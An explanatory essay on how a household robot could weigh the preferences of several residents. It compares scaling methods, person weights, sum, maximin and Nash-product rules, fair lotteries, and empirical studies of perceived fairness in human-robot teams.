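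The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the 0-to-1 rule is the only way to compare people's preferences, and that it is unfair. He concluded that well-being can't simply be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only way to compare preferences. The existence of other scales also counts against that claim.

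### Range or variance?

Scaling by range uses only a user's best and worst options. Amartya Sen pointed out that other rules look just as symmetrical. One such rule gives each user's worst option 0 and makes the scores of all the options add up to 1. But this rule gives users with mirror-image preferences different influence for no good reason. Suppose the robot could do any of ten jobs next. If nine suit one user equally and the tenth is terrible, each of the nine scores only 0.11 more than the tenth. If another user finds one job wonderful and the other nine equally bad, the gap is 1, so the second user gets nine times the influence of the first.

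MacAskill and colleagues prefer to scale by variance, which measures how widely all of a user's scores spread around their average. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same for a robot with several users. The robot subtracts each user's average score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For the three hallway actions, the standard deviations are 0.33 for Ana, 0.20 for Ben and 0.25 for Chloe. The totals become 0.79 for vacuuming, 1.23 for mopping and −2.01 for waiting, so mopping wins again. If the sign is missing, this method also reduces to a majority vote, and vacuuming wins.

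Range scaling and variance scaling give more different results when users' scores are distributed differently. Suppose five of the ten jobs are noisy and five quiet, and Ben gives 0 to every noisy job and 1 to every quiet one. Ana gives 0 to waxing the stairs, 1 to fitting a handrail and about 0.5 to everything else. Both sets of scores already run from 0 to 1, so range scaling doesn't change them. Ana's scores then have little effect on most choices, because most of them are about equal, while Ben's often differ by a full point. The standard deviation is 0.50 for Ben and 0.22 for Ana, so variance scaling makes Ana's preferences count about 2.2 times as much relative to Ben's as they do under range scaling.

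MacAskill and colleagues argue for giving users' scores equal variance mainly because it gives everybody an equal say. On a graph with one axis for each action, each user's scores mark a point. A user who is indifferent among all the actions lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice, so distance from the diagonal measures influence. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal variance means equal influence. But if distance means the largest gap along any single axis, an equal say requires equal ranges instead. They concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

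They also defend variance scaling with an argument about voting power. Suppose one user's weight rises slightly before anyone knows which decisions will come up or what the others want. Under variance scaling, the expected benefit to that user, measured on their own rescaled scores, is the same whichever user it is. Both arguments concern influence rather than welfare, and someone with much more to lose than the others might reasonably claim more than an equal say.

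Variance also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the robot counts vacuuming from the left and vacuuming from the right as separate actions, mopping's lead over vacuuming falls from 0.44 to 0.29, although nobody's preferences have changed. Duplicates don't affect range scaling.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend calculating the variance over all the situations a decision maker might face, weighted by how likely each was at the outset. This avoids the cycles and allows some decisions to have higher stakes for one user than for another. They admit this method is much harder to apply. A manufacturer could approximate it with a standard list of a few hundred household decisions, but the choice of list would affect which users get more influence.

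### Building the comparison from agreements

Users may find it easier to agree on a particular trade-off than on how much each of them counts. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, show how a few such agreements can determine all the person weights. They start from the extended Pareto rule. If two groups with no members in common both prefer one option to another, the combined group must prefer it too. When each group has one member, this is the ordinary Pareto principle.

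By Harsanyi's theorem, the utility function of a pair is then a weighted average of the two users' own functions:

u_ij = αu_i + (1 − α)u_j

The pair can find α by agreeing on the utility of one outcome. Suppose this outcome has a utility of p_i for user i and a higher one, p_j, for user j, and they negotiate a figure p_ij in between for the pair. Putting these numbers into the average gives p_ij = αp_i + (1 − α)p_j, and therefore

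α = (p_j − p_ij)/(p_j − p_i)

If the two users start at 0.25 and 0.45 and settle on 0.35, α is 0.5 and they count equally. The compromise can't be at either end of the range, because then one user would have no weight.

A single agreement fixes the pair's utility for every other outcome, as Baucells and Sarin illustrate with sums of money:

| Outcome | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
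| First person's utility | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second person's utility | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |

The two people agree that $500 has a utility of 0.55 for them as a pair, so α = (0.75 − 0.55)/(0.75 − 0.50) = 0.8. The pair's utility for $200 must then be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24. Suppose they instead negotiate this figure separately and settle on 0.32, which also lies between their individual utilities of 0.20 and 0.40.

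One lottery pays $500 with a 60% chance and nothing otherwise. A second pays $200 with a 75% chance, $1,000 with a 12% chance and nothing otherwise. The first person's expected utilities for the two lotteries are 0.30 and 0.27, and the second person's are 0.45 and 0.42, so both prefer the first lottery. But the pair's expected utilities are 0.33 and 0.36, so a robot that followed both compromises would choose the second. If the pair's utility for $200 were 0.24, the second lottery's expected utility would fall to 0.30 and the robot would choose the first.

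A group utility function that only slightly violates the Pareto conditions is still close to a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the violation is no more than a given amount, the function is within half that amount of such a sum.

Two agreements between pairs of users are enough to determine a utility function for a household of three. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed on a joint utility function, and Ben and Chloe have agreed on another. The function for all three must be a weighted average of Ana and Ben's joint function and Chloe's own, and also a weighted average of Ben and Chloe's joint function and Ana's own. If the three users' own functions differ enough, only one function meets both requirements. In general, n users need n − 1 such agreements, which together must link everyone.

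Each agreement sets an exchange rate between two users' scores. If one of Ben's units is worth two of Ana's, and one of Chloe's is worth three of Ben's, then one of Chloe's must be worth six of Ana's. A separate agreement between Ana and Chloe at any other rate would contradict the first two. Alon and Lehrer's later paper, *Cardinality and Utilitarianism through social interactions*, derives both the person weights and the users' utility scales from how the preferences of groups relate to those of their subgroups.

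Since the three residents share the same attribute scores, they can also bargain over attribute weights, and the same formula applies. Ana gives quiet a weight of 0.1 and Ben gives it 0.7. If they agree on a common weight of 0.40, then α = (0.7 − 0.40)/(0.7 − 0.1) = 0.5, so Ana and Ben count equally. If Ana and Chloe also count equally, the totals are unchanged and the robot vacuums. If Ana and Ben agree on 0.45, α falls to 0.42 and Ben counts 1.4 times as much as Ana. The totals become 2.12 for vacuuming and 2.21 for mopping, so the robot mops. The robot's choice changes at a common weight of about 0.43.

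When Ana and Ben raise their joint weight for quiet from 0.40 to 0.45, they also lower their joint weight for safety from 0.45 to 0.41, though they could easily think they had discussed only noise. They can't offset this by setting safety at 0.50, because that would leave only 0.05 for cleanliness, and even Ben wants at least 0.1 for that. If Ben and Chloe then split the difference between their own weights for quiet, 0.7 and 0.2, they also arrive at 0.45. But this midpoint counts Ben and Chloe equally, which contradicts the other two agreements.

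Baucells and Sarin therefore advise against relying on the minimum number of agreements. They would show both people the weights and rankings that a compromise implies, then let them revise the compromise. They also assume, optimistically, that every pair can reach one. In one product decision, the marketing department wanted an early launch and the research department wanted better features, and having a vice president present greatly helped them agree. A household may have nobody in that position. If Ben is the better negotiator, he may gain influence over every later decision by holding out for an extra 0.05 on noise.

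Compromises about money can also reflect what each user can afford. Baucells and Sarin allow a pair to agree on how much they would jointly pay for an improvement. This suits departments that spend the same company's money, but in a home, Ana may offer less than Chloe for a safer floor only because she has a smaller pension.

### Who may set the person weights?

A person weight adjusts for how much a user has at stake and also sets how much that user's interests matter compared with other people's. If Ana gets a weight of 1.5 because a fall would harm her more than any noise could harm Ben, the household may still be treating the two as equals. But if Chloe gets 1.5 because she bought the robot, the household is treating her interests as more important than other people's. A designer should record these two factors as separate numbers and multiply them, because different people are qualified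 to judge each one.

Keeney describes how one person could set the weights. The assessor first decides which user's rise from 0 to 1 matters most, then finds the smaller rise for that user that matters as much as a full rise for each of the others. Suppose Ana's carer judges that raising Ana from 0 to 0.8 matters as much as raising Ben from 0 to 1, and that raising Ana from 0 to 0.7 matters as much as raising Chloe from 0 to 1. The weights for Ana, Ben and Chloe are then in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.7. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, and the robot vacuums. Keeney admits that this is difficult, because the assessor has to imagine what each score means to each person and then compare them using the assessor's own values.

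A carer can help with the first job because judging what a fall would do to Ana takes knowledge of her health. That knowledge doesn't qualify the carer to decide that Ana matters more than Ben. The owner can reasonably claim the right to decide where the robot may go and when it may run. Giving the owner a higher weight would go much further, because it would also make Ana's safety count for less in every decision. It would be better to give the owner a few explicit rights instead.

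The manufacturer has to supply some weights, because the robot must work on its first day. Equal weights on a fixed scale are the easiest default to explain, and the household can then correct them for known differences in stakes. But the manufacturer has a reason to favour whoever pays for the robot. Neither the manufacturer nor lawmakers can assess the stakes in a particular home, but lawmakers could forbid weights that depend on who paid or that count disabled residents for less. Within such limits, the users have the best claim to set the weights, provided someone represents those who can't negotiate.

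Harsanyi's theorem also allows a user's weight to depend on what that user wants. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives two examples. A planner could paternalistically give almost no weight to people whose preferences show "bad taste", or could protect a minority by giving extra weight to people whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. The second policy might help Ben, who is outnumbered on noise, but his weight would fall if another resident started taking calls at home, even if his own needs stayed the same. Börgers and Choo rule out this policy by requiring the comparison between two people to depend only on their preferences.

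They also show how a planner's choices reveal the weights, which could help an inspector audit a robot whose manufacturer keeps its weights secret. The inspector moves one percentage point of probability from Ana's worst action to her best, then finds how many points must move from Ben's best action to his worst to leave the robot indifferent. With the original hallway totals, the answer is 0.80/0.43, or 1.86 points. If the robot scaled everyone from 0 to 1, it would be 1 point. Each change must affect only Ana or only Ben, so the inspector would need more than the three hallway actions.

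Capping each user's weight can prevent the worst abuses without settling the exact weights. In *A Note on a Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, Dias and Sarabando propose several limits, including one that gives no user more than half of the total weight. Vetschera and colleagues use this limit in their simulation. Under it, a user who gives an action 1 and its rival 0 can't impose that action if everybody else does the opposite.

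This cap restricts small groups much more than large ones. In the simulation, it excluded about three quarters of the randomly drawn weights for groups of three, but fewer than 4% for groups of nine. In a care home with nine residents, it would let one resident count eight times as much as each of the others. The designer would need a lower cap, perhaps one that limits the ratio between any two residents' weights.

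### How much depends on the weights?

If a, b and c are the person weights of Ana, Ben and Chloe, mopping beats vacuuming when

0.43b > 0.30a + 0.21c

If Ana and Chloe each have a weight of 1, the robot mops when Ben's weight is above 0.51/0.43, or about 1.19. Rescaling over the three actions and agreeing on 0.45 for quiet each push Ben past this threshold. The robot also mops if Ana counts less than 0.73 times as much as each of the others, or if Chloe counts less than 0.62 times as much.

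The robot can also check how often each action wins across all possible weights. If every division of the total weight among the three residents is equally likely, vacuuming wins about 60% of the time, mopping wins about 40%, and waiting never wins. Limiting each resident to at most half of the total weight raises mopping's share only to 44%. Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera develop this kind of analysis in *Group decision making with incomplete information* for cases where the users' own preferences are also uncertain. The percentages show how easily the result could change, but 60% is not a reason to vacuum, since nobody has shown that all weights are equally reasonable.

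A rough comparison between people may be enough. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) shows that even very weak assumptions about how people's well-being compares can sometimes narrow the options considerably. If the residents agree only that nobody should count more than 1.1 times as much as anyone else, vacuuming wins whatever the exact weights are. If they allow ratios up to 1.5, either vacuuming or mopping could win.

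Few people have an opinion about the number 1.19, so the robot should then ask about the case itself. It could ask the residents whether sparing Ben the noise is worth a wetter, dirtier floor for Ana and Chloe. If they say yes, and Ana and Chloe count equally, Ben's weight must be above 1.19. The robot can try a weight in that range on another decision, such as whether to run the dishwasher while Ben is asleep, and ask whether the residents accept that result too.

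## Should the robot maximise the total or protect the user who fares worst?

A robot that adds the three residents' scores with equal person weights will vacuum, and it will do so again at the next spill if the same people are at home. Ben scores 0.30 each time, far below the others, but the robot will still choose to vacuum as long as Ana and Chloe together gain more than he loses. A designer who finds this unfair can keep the scores and change the aggregation rule.

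The best-known alternatives are maximin and the Nash product. Maximin ranks each action by the score of the user who fares worst. The Nash product multiplies the users' scores. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950 for bargaining problems.

| Rule | Vacuum | Mop | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Nash product | 0.216 | 0.258 | 0.014 |

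Both alternatives favour mopping, but for different reasons, and they can go wrong in different ways.

### The case for each rule

Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls defended opposite rules with similar thought experiments, in which someone chooses how a society should work without knowing which of its members they will be. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility. In the hallway, this chooser ranks the actions by their average score and picks the vacuum. Rawls's chooser considers only the worst position and picks the mop. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Harsanyi's rule treats people equally before they know their positions but doesn't guarantee against extreme inequality afterwards. Rawls's rule makes the worst position as good as possible but doesn't account for how everyone else fares.

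Considering only the user who fares worst can impose large losses on the others for a small gain. Given a choice between scores of 0.59 for all three users and scores of 0.58, 1 and 1, a maximin robot picks the first, which gives one person 0.01 more and the other two 0.41 less each. It would also put a resident with constant migraines, whose scores never rise far, ahead of everyone else for as long as it could find any small improvement to make for that resident.

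Maximin also requires the robot to know who is worst off. Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, describes a host who can make only one drink for two guests. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first guest gives coffee 6, tea 4 and hot chocolate 3. The second gives hot chocolate 8, tea 7 and coffee 6. Coffee has both the highest total and the highest minimum. But Kirkwood warns that the numbers may not mean the same to both guests. The second might reserve 1 to 3 for drinks he would never touch, while the first gives 1 to a drink that is barely acceptable. Subtracting 3 from each of the second guest's scores corrects for this. Coffee still has the highest total, because every drink's total falls by 3, but tea now has the highest minimum.

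So maximising the sum requires judging how the users' units compare, while maximin requires judging how their levels compare. The judgement about levels is unreliable in the hallway example. Ben has the lowest score if the robot vacuums, but a score of 0 may be much worse for Ana, who could fall, than for him. If her zero is more than 0.30 below his and Chloe's, mopping leaves her below 0.30 on their scale, and a maximin robot should vacuum.

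The Nash product doesn't require the users' scores to have comparable units. Doubling all of Ben's scores doubles the product for every action and leaves the ranking unchanged, because the ranking depends only on proportional changes. Switching from the mop to the vacuum raises Ana's score by 50% and Chloe's by 36% but cuts Ben's by 59%. Since 1.50 × 1.36 × 0.41 is less than 1, mopping has the higher product. But proportions depend on where zero is. If the designer lowered the zero of Ben's scale by 0.12 to allow for an outcome worse than the present zero, vacuuming would have the higher product.

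In bargaining, each party's utility is measured from what they get if there is no deal. If the default in the hallway is to put up the sign and wait, only mopping makes all three residents better off than the default, so the product again favours mopping. But this gives Ben a veto over the vacuum simply because he does well under the default, and it is hard to see why anyone should be entitled to have the puddle left there.

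### Rules between the extremes

A designer may want to protect the worst-off user without letting that user decide everything. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a rule by Hooker and Williams that switches between the sum and maximin. With two people, it adds their scores if they are at least a chosen distance Δ apart, and otherwise looks only at the lower score. For n people, the group value is

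W = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(u_min, u_i − Δ)

where u_min is the lowest score. Anyone within Δ of the worst-off user counts as if they were equally badly off, and the first term prevents a jump when somebody crosses that line. With Δ = 0.2, vacuuming gets 2.00 and mopping 2.17. The robot vacuums if Δ is below 0.09 and mops if it is above.

This rule has two drawbacks. First, when all the scores are close together, only the lowest one counts, so outcomes that differ a good deal for the other users can tie. The paper considers breaking such ties with a small bonus for the total, but notes that the bonus does not make outcomes more equitable among those users. Second, the rule stops giving special protection to the user who is behind when the gap is large. If the robot vacuums, Ben trails Ana by 0.60, so his score is simply added to hers. One could argue that helping someone so far behind may leave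 the others too much worse off, but many people would say that whoever is furthest behind has the strongest claim to help.

Keeney and Kirkwood offer a more gradual compromise. They use the multiplicative formula for combining attributes but replace the attribute scores with the users' utilities. Tamura (1986), in *Multiobjective Decision Making*, explains that this extension relies on utility independence between people. For example, the robot's attitude to a gamble on Ana's utility must not depend on how well Ben and Chloe are doing.

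If the robot treats all the users alike, the designer has one number to choose. This is k, the group value of an outcome that is perfect for one user and as bad as possible for the other two. At k = 1/3, the rule is the ordinary sum. The smaller k is, the less it counts to satisfy one person alone, and as k approaches zero the ranking approaches that of the Nash product. Treating the hallway values as utilities gives these results:

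| k | K | Vacuum | Mop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.81 | 0.552 | 0.538 |
| 0.05 | 57.7 | 0.368 | 0.380 |

The choice between the vacuum and the mop changes when k is about 0.105. The household can find its own k with a standard gamble, in which residents compare a certain outcome with a risky one. The certain outcome fully satisfies one resident and gives the other two the worst of everything, while the gamble either fully satisfies all three or gives all three the worst. k is the chance of success at which the two options seem equally good. Someone who answers 20% should accept the vacuum, and someone who answers 5% should want the mop. The answers may not be very reliable, and people who can guess which resident they will usually be have a reason to distort theirs.

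Any k other than one third conflicts with the Pareto principle in some gambles. At k = 0.2, an outcome that is perfect for Ana and Ben but worst for Chloe has a group value of 0.512, more than twice the 0.2 for satisfying Ana alone. The robot therefore prefers a coin toss that Ana and Ben win or lose together, worth 0.256, to one that exactly one of them wins, worth 0.2. Each user has the same expected score in both tosses, and the proof of Harsanyi's theorem depends on the robot valuing them equally. If the loser of the second toss gets a score of 0.05 instead of 0, that toss becomes better for both Ana and Ben, but its group value is only 0.216 and the robot still chooses the first. *Risk Sharing* (2013), a paper on group decisions, mentions Kirkwood's later discussion of this conflict between equity and the Pareto principle.

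The independence condition can fail too. A robot might reasonably accept a risky plan for Ana when everyone else is comfortable but reject it when Ben is already badly off. For such cases, Tamura proposes assessing the group's attitude to one person's utility at several levels of the other person's, then interpolating between the resulting curves. This is more realistic but adds questions to an interview that is already hard to complete.

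### Fair chances or fair results?

Suppose Ana and Chloe both need the robot for the next hour, need it equally badly, and can't share it. Whoever gets it scores 1 and the other scores 0. The total is 1 whether the robot helps Ana or tosses a coin, so a robot that maximises the total could do either. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both users a chance. The economist Peter Diamond used an example like this in 1967 to argue against Harsanyi.

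A court took the same view in the case of Holmes, which Epstein and Segal (1992) recall in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. Holmes was a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because a lottery guards against partiality. The same reason applies to robots, because a household can check a recorded coin toss more easily than a scoring formula that favours whoever bought the robot.

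Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) explain in *Fairness and risk attitudes* why so many rules fail to favour the coin toss. Suppose a rule values each possible result regardless of how likely it was, and then combines those values. Heads means Ana gets the robot and tails means Chloe does. If the rule values these results equally, it can't rank the toss above just helping Ana. Maximin and the product also have this problem when the robot applies them to results.

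The philosopher John Broome replies that the results should be described more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, so the loser of a toss might score 0.1 instead of 0. The toss then totals 1.1, and even a robot that adds scores would choose it. But a designer could justify almost any rule this way, by adding points until it gives the desired answer. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description but deny that this alone resolves the problem. They also consider whether an even chance of getting help could be worth more to a person than half the value of getting it. If the chance is worth 0.6 to each person, the toss totals 1.2. They find that the most commonly defended alternatives to expected utility support this only under rather special assumptions, and they favour a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake.

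Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. One of his objections was that if tossing a coin is fairer than choosing Ana, then it should also be fairer to toss again after Ana wins, so the robot would never help anyone. Epstein and Segal reply that the first toss changes the situation, because Chloe has had her chance and she and Ana no longer have equal claims.

Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal answer that a coin toss is appropriate only when the competing claims are equally strong, and that if nature has already tossed the coin, another toss could make matters worse. A household robot then faces the hard question of whether Ana's poor balance is a lottery she lost fairly or a reason to help her first. Most people would surely say it is a reason to help her first.

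Harsanyi's third reply was that people who act on behalf of others must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs, and he took these standards to include expected utility theory. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) uses this argument against him. People are usually more careful when they act for others than when they act for themselves, but one of Harsanyi's conditions requires society to have exactly the same attitude to risk as its members. A robot that met this condition could not be more cautious with Ana's safety than she is.

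Epstein and Segal also show what a rule that favours the toss could look like. They keep the Pareto principle but drop expected utility for the group. In its place, they use two conditions about options that are equally good for the group. The first is that a lottery giving one option a two-thirds chance and the other a one-third chance is as good as the lottery with the chances swapped, and likewise for other odds. The second is that if users disagree about which option is better, an even toss is better than either. With a technical condition, it follows that the group value is a quadratic function of the users' expected utilities. A version that treats users alike is

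W = λ Σ u_i² + Σ_{i≠j} u_i u_j

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. (At λ = 1, this is the square of the sum, so it ranks actions as the sum does.) With λ = 0.5, always helping Ana has a value of 0.5 and the toss has a value of 0.75. Yet a robot with this rule still vacuums the hallway, whatever λ is within this range. A designer can therefore care about fair chances without giving Ben any more protection than the sum does.

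If a robot takes users' chances into account when it makes a plan, it must still do so after the outcome is known. Suppose Ana and Chloe both want the robot for a long job worth 10 points, and it also has time for two short jobs. One short job is worth 2 points to either of them, and two are worth 3. (The numbers come from an example by Epstein and Segal about health and money.) A robot that maximises the product of expected scores plans to toss a coin for the long job and do one short job for each, so each expects 7 points. Then Ana wins the toss. If the robot now multiplies the scores again, its original plan gives 12 × 2 = 24, while doing both short jobs for Chloe gives 10 × 3 = 30, so it would break its promise to do a short job for Ana.

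To keep the promise, the robot must include the scores Ana and Chloe would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which are 2 and 12. The updated value is u_A u_C + 12u_A + 2u_C. This is 172 for the original plan and 156 for the change, so the robot keeps the original plan.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) goes further and models a planner whose choices are random in general. Under this model, the planner prefers the lottery in Diamond's example. The planner should also choose at random when people's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, since there is then no stronger case for one option than for the others.

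### Combining scores before or after averaging

The same issue arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from several rewards at once, such as one for each user. The robot has to combine these rewards into one number. It can combine the users' totals for each possible course of events and then average the results (the expected scalarised return), or it can average each user's total first and then combine the averages (the scalarised expected return).

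The order makes no difference for a sum, but it can reverse the choice under other rules. An example is the earlier choice between tossing a coin to decide whom the robot helps and dividing its time so that Ana and Chloe get 0.45 each.

| Rule | Order | Toss | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Either | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Product | Combine, then average | 0 | 0.20 |
| Product | Average, then combine | 0.25 | 0.20 |
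| Maximin | Combine, then average | 0 | 0.45 |
| Maximin | Average, then combine | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Combining first protects people from bad results, while averaging first gives them fair chances. If the choice comes up only once, a designer who worries about leaving somebody with nothing should combine first. If it comes up every day, averaging first makes more sense, because each user's results will approach the average. Averaging first also satisfies the Pareto principle.

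Both orders make learning harder unless the rule is a sum. When a robot adds rewards, it can ignore the past and choose whatever will earn the most from now on. If it multiplies the users' totals for the day, the best job at four o'clock depends on how much help each user has already had, so its description of the situation must include a record of the day.

### Dividing risk on the road

Self-driving cars were an early example of machines that divide risk among people. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) describe a planner that estimates the risk to each road user on every path the car could take. It combines five principles: reduce the total risk, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, consider responsibility, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

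These principles can favour different paths. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist on either of two paths. On the first, the passenger's risk is 1 and the cyclist's is 5, in some very small unit. On the second, which is closer to the oncoming traffic, the passenger's risk is 4 and the cyclist's is 3. The first path has the lower total risk, while the second has the lower maximum and the smaller gap. If the maximum acceptable risk is 4.5, the car can't take the first path. Equality is a poor guide on its own, because raising the passenger's risk from 1 to 5 on the first path would close the gap without helping the cyclist.

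The planner's weights settle conflicts between the cyclist and the passenger. Simulation can show the effects of those weights, but not whether a small cut in the cyclist's risk justifies a larger rise in the passenger's. The car also can't offset a decision against the cyclist by favouring them later, since it will probably never meet them again. A household robot has more options because it serves the same people repeatedly.

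### When the same choice comes up again

If spills are frequent, the robot can alternate between actions, so each user's average score across spills matters more than their score for any one spill.

| Habit | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always vacuum | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Mop two spills in three | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Mop four spills in five | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Always mop | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

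Mopping two spills in three gives almost exactly the highest product of averages. Mopping about four in five gives the highest possible minimum average, 0.64 before rounding down for a convenient schedule. Maximin recommends mopping for a single spill, but always mopping is worse for the worst-off user than this mix, so even a designer who cares only about the worst-off should let the robot vacuum sometimes.

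The robot can produce such a pattern without a schedule by keeping a running total for each user and choosing the action that makes the lowest total as high as possible. If the totals start at zero, the robot mops the first three spills, which brings Ana to 1.80, Ben to 2.19 and Chloe to 1.77. At the fourth spill, mopping would leave Chloe lowest at 2.36, while vacuuming would leave Ben lowest at 2.49, so the robot vacuums. Unlike a schedule, this method also works when the spills and the users' scores vary.

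The household should keep serious safety risks out of the account, because a quiet week in April doesn't make up for a broken hip in March. It must also decide when the account starts. If Ben moves in after Ana has put up with a year of noisy robots, he might start level with her, or she might start with a credit. Epstein and Segal face a similar problem with the chances people have had in the past, and their theory leaves open both the starting date and the weights on that date.

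A simpler safeguard is to guarantee each user a minimum share of the robot's service. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020) built this guarantee into a learning algorithm in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*. The robot must repeatedly decide which teammate gets the next resource, such as a part for an assembly, without knowing at first who will use it best. A standard method scores each person by their average performance so far plus a bonus, which is larger for people the robot has tried less often, and picks the person with the highest score. Without a guaranteed minimum, this method eventually almost stops choosing the weaker teammate.

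Their strict version divides the task into blocks and reserves a turn in each block for every person. With two people and a minimum share of 25%, a block has four turns: one for each person and two open. With a minimum of 33%, one turn in three is open, and at 50% none is. A looser version guarantees the share only on average, by sometimes choosing a person at random. They prove a limit on how much performance the robot loses while it learns who is better. But the proof for the strict version compares the robot with an ideal one that has the same reserved turns, so it doesn't measure how much reserving turns lowers performance.

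To measure that, Claure and colleagues recruited 290 people online to play Tetris in pairs and analysed the data of 282. The algorithm decided 30 times who would control the next seven pieces. Among the players who did worse than their partners, those guaranteed 33% of the turns trusted the system more than those guaranteed 25% (p = 0.037). Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but not quite significantly (p = 0.061). Team scores did not differ significantly, though the median score was highest with equal turns. The researchers suggest that weaker players may try less hard when they get few turns.

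This is encouraging for minimum shares, but with about 47 pairs per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest loss in performance. The gap in skill between Tetris players may also be smaller than the gap between a trained nurse and a visitor, and the experiment used no physical robot. Trust differed significantly between the three conditions, but players' ratings of how fair the division was did not. Some players evidently thought that the better player deserved more turns. One wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

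A minimum share of turns also doesn't guarantee that a user benefits from them. The robot could give Ben a quiet clean-up one time in four, but always on days when he has no calls.

### What people regard as fair

Equal turns are only one possible standard, and people don't distinguish between the standards. Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021), in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, showed 95 people a one-minute animation of a robot preparing a restaurant with two workers, Chris and Pat. Everyone did six tasks. The researchers varied whether the robot divided its time equally between the workers, and whether both workers did the same share of the tasks they were best at.

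Viewers rated the robot's division of time at 5.59 out of 7 when it was equal and 4.17 when the robot spent all its time with Chris. But they also rated the division of time lower when the tasks were unbalanced (4.51 rather than 5.33), although the question was only about time. So a robot that tracks only its time, and divides it equally, may still seem unfair because of something it doesn't track. However, the imbalances were extreme, and the viewers were judging a cartoon about strangers.

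People may judge differently when they are on the team. In Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, participants decorated cookies in a virtual bakery with a program they believed was a human partner. One robot assigned the cookies for speed. Another tried to equalise how far both partners could use their skills and follow their preferences. The simulation predicted the maximum fairness rating of 7 for the second robot, but six participants gave it an average of 3.33, compared with 2.67 for the fast one. Teams also decorated fewer cookies with the second robot, averaging 19.23 instead of 24.55. The more capable partner seems to have wanted more of the work they were good at.

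The researchers then borrowed a standard from the psychology of work, on which a division is fair when everyone gets the same ratio of rewards to contributions:

F = (rewards of A / ability of A) − (rewards of B / ability of B)

Rewards here mean how much of the assigned work suits a person's preferences, and F = 0 is perfectly fair. A new robot gave this standard 30% of the weight and speed 70%. On average, seven people rated its overall fairness at 5.00 and the fast robot's at 4.86. They also rated it higher for taking account of preferences, 5.14 against 3.71, but of the four asked which robot they would work with next time, two chose each. These samples are far too small to establish much, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. In the procedure the researchers describe, participants worked with the fast robot first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences.

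Even if larger studies confirm the result, the standard would be a bad one for a home, though it is better suited to colleagues who share a job. It implies that someone with half the ability should get half the reward, so Ana would get less help because she is frail.

Other studies have tested whether a robot can recover after treating someone unfairly. In Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, 40 people played two-minute games of Space Invaders against a robot while a second robot, Nao, assisted. In one game, Nao helped both players equally. In another, it helped only one player for the first minute and then both equally. In a third, it helped both equally for the first minute and then only one. The favoured player was the other robot for half of the participants and the participant for the other half.

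Participants rated Nao's overall fairness at 3.48 out of 5 after the equal game, 1.60 when the unfairness came early and 1.63 when it came late. A fair second minute therefore did little to improve the overall rating. When participants watched a recording of the game with early unfairness, their ratings fell from 2.88 to 1.92 by the middle and recovered only to 2.22 by the end. Participants whom Nao favoured rated it somewhat higher overall than those it neglected, 2.45 against 1.96, but this difference was not significant.

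The experiment didn't test whether making up for past losses helps, because Nao returned to equal help without giving the neglected player anything extra. The equal game always came first, so the order of the games may explain some of the drop. Two minutes may also have been too short for players to forgive the robot.

Ahmad and Fukuchi (2026), in *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, offer an explanation for the weak recovery. In their model, a person watches whom the robot helps and uses Bayes' rule to infer α, the weight it gives to that person's interests relative to the competitor's. Perceived fairness is

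f = (1 − c) × 0.5 + c × g(μ)

where μ is the person's estimate of α and c is their confidence in it. The function g is 1 when the robot seems to weight both sides equally, and falls to 0 when it seems to care about only one. Someone with an estimate of 0.5 but little confidence, say c = 0.1, gives a neutral rating of 0.55, which rises to 0.95 once c reaches 0.9. A long run of help for one side is strong evidence of bias, and a balanced sequence afterwards is weaker evidence against it, so the rating falls fast and recovers slowly.

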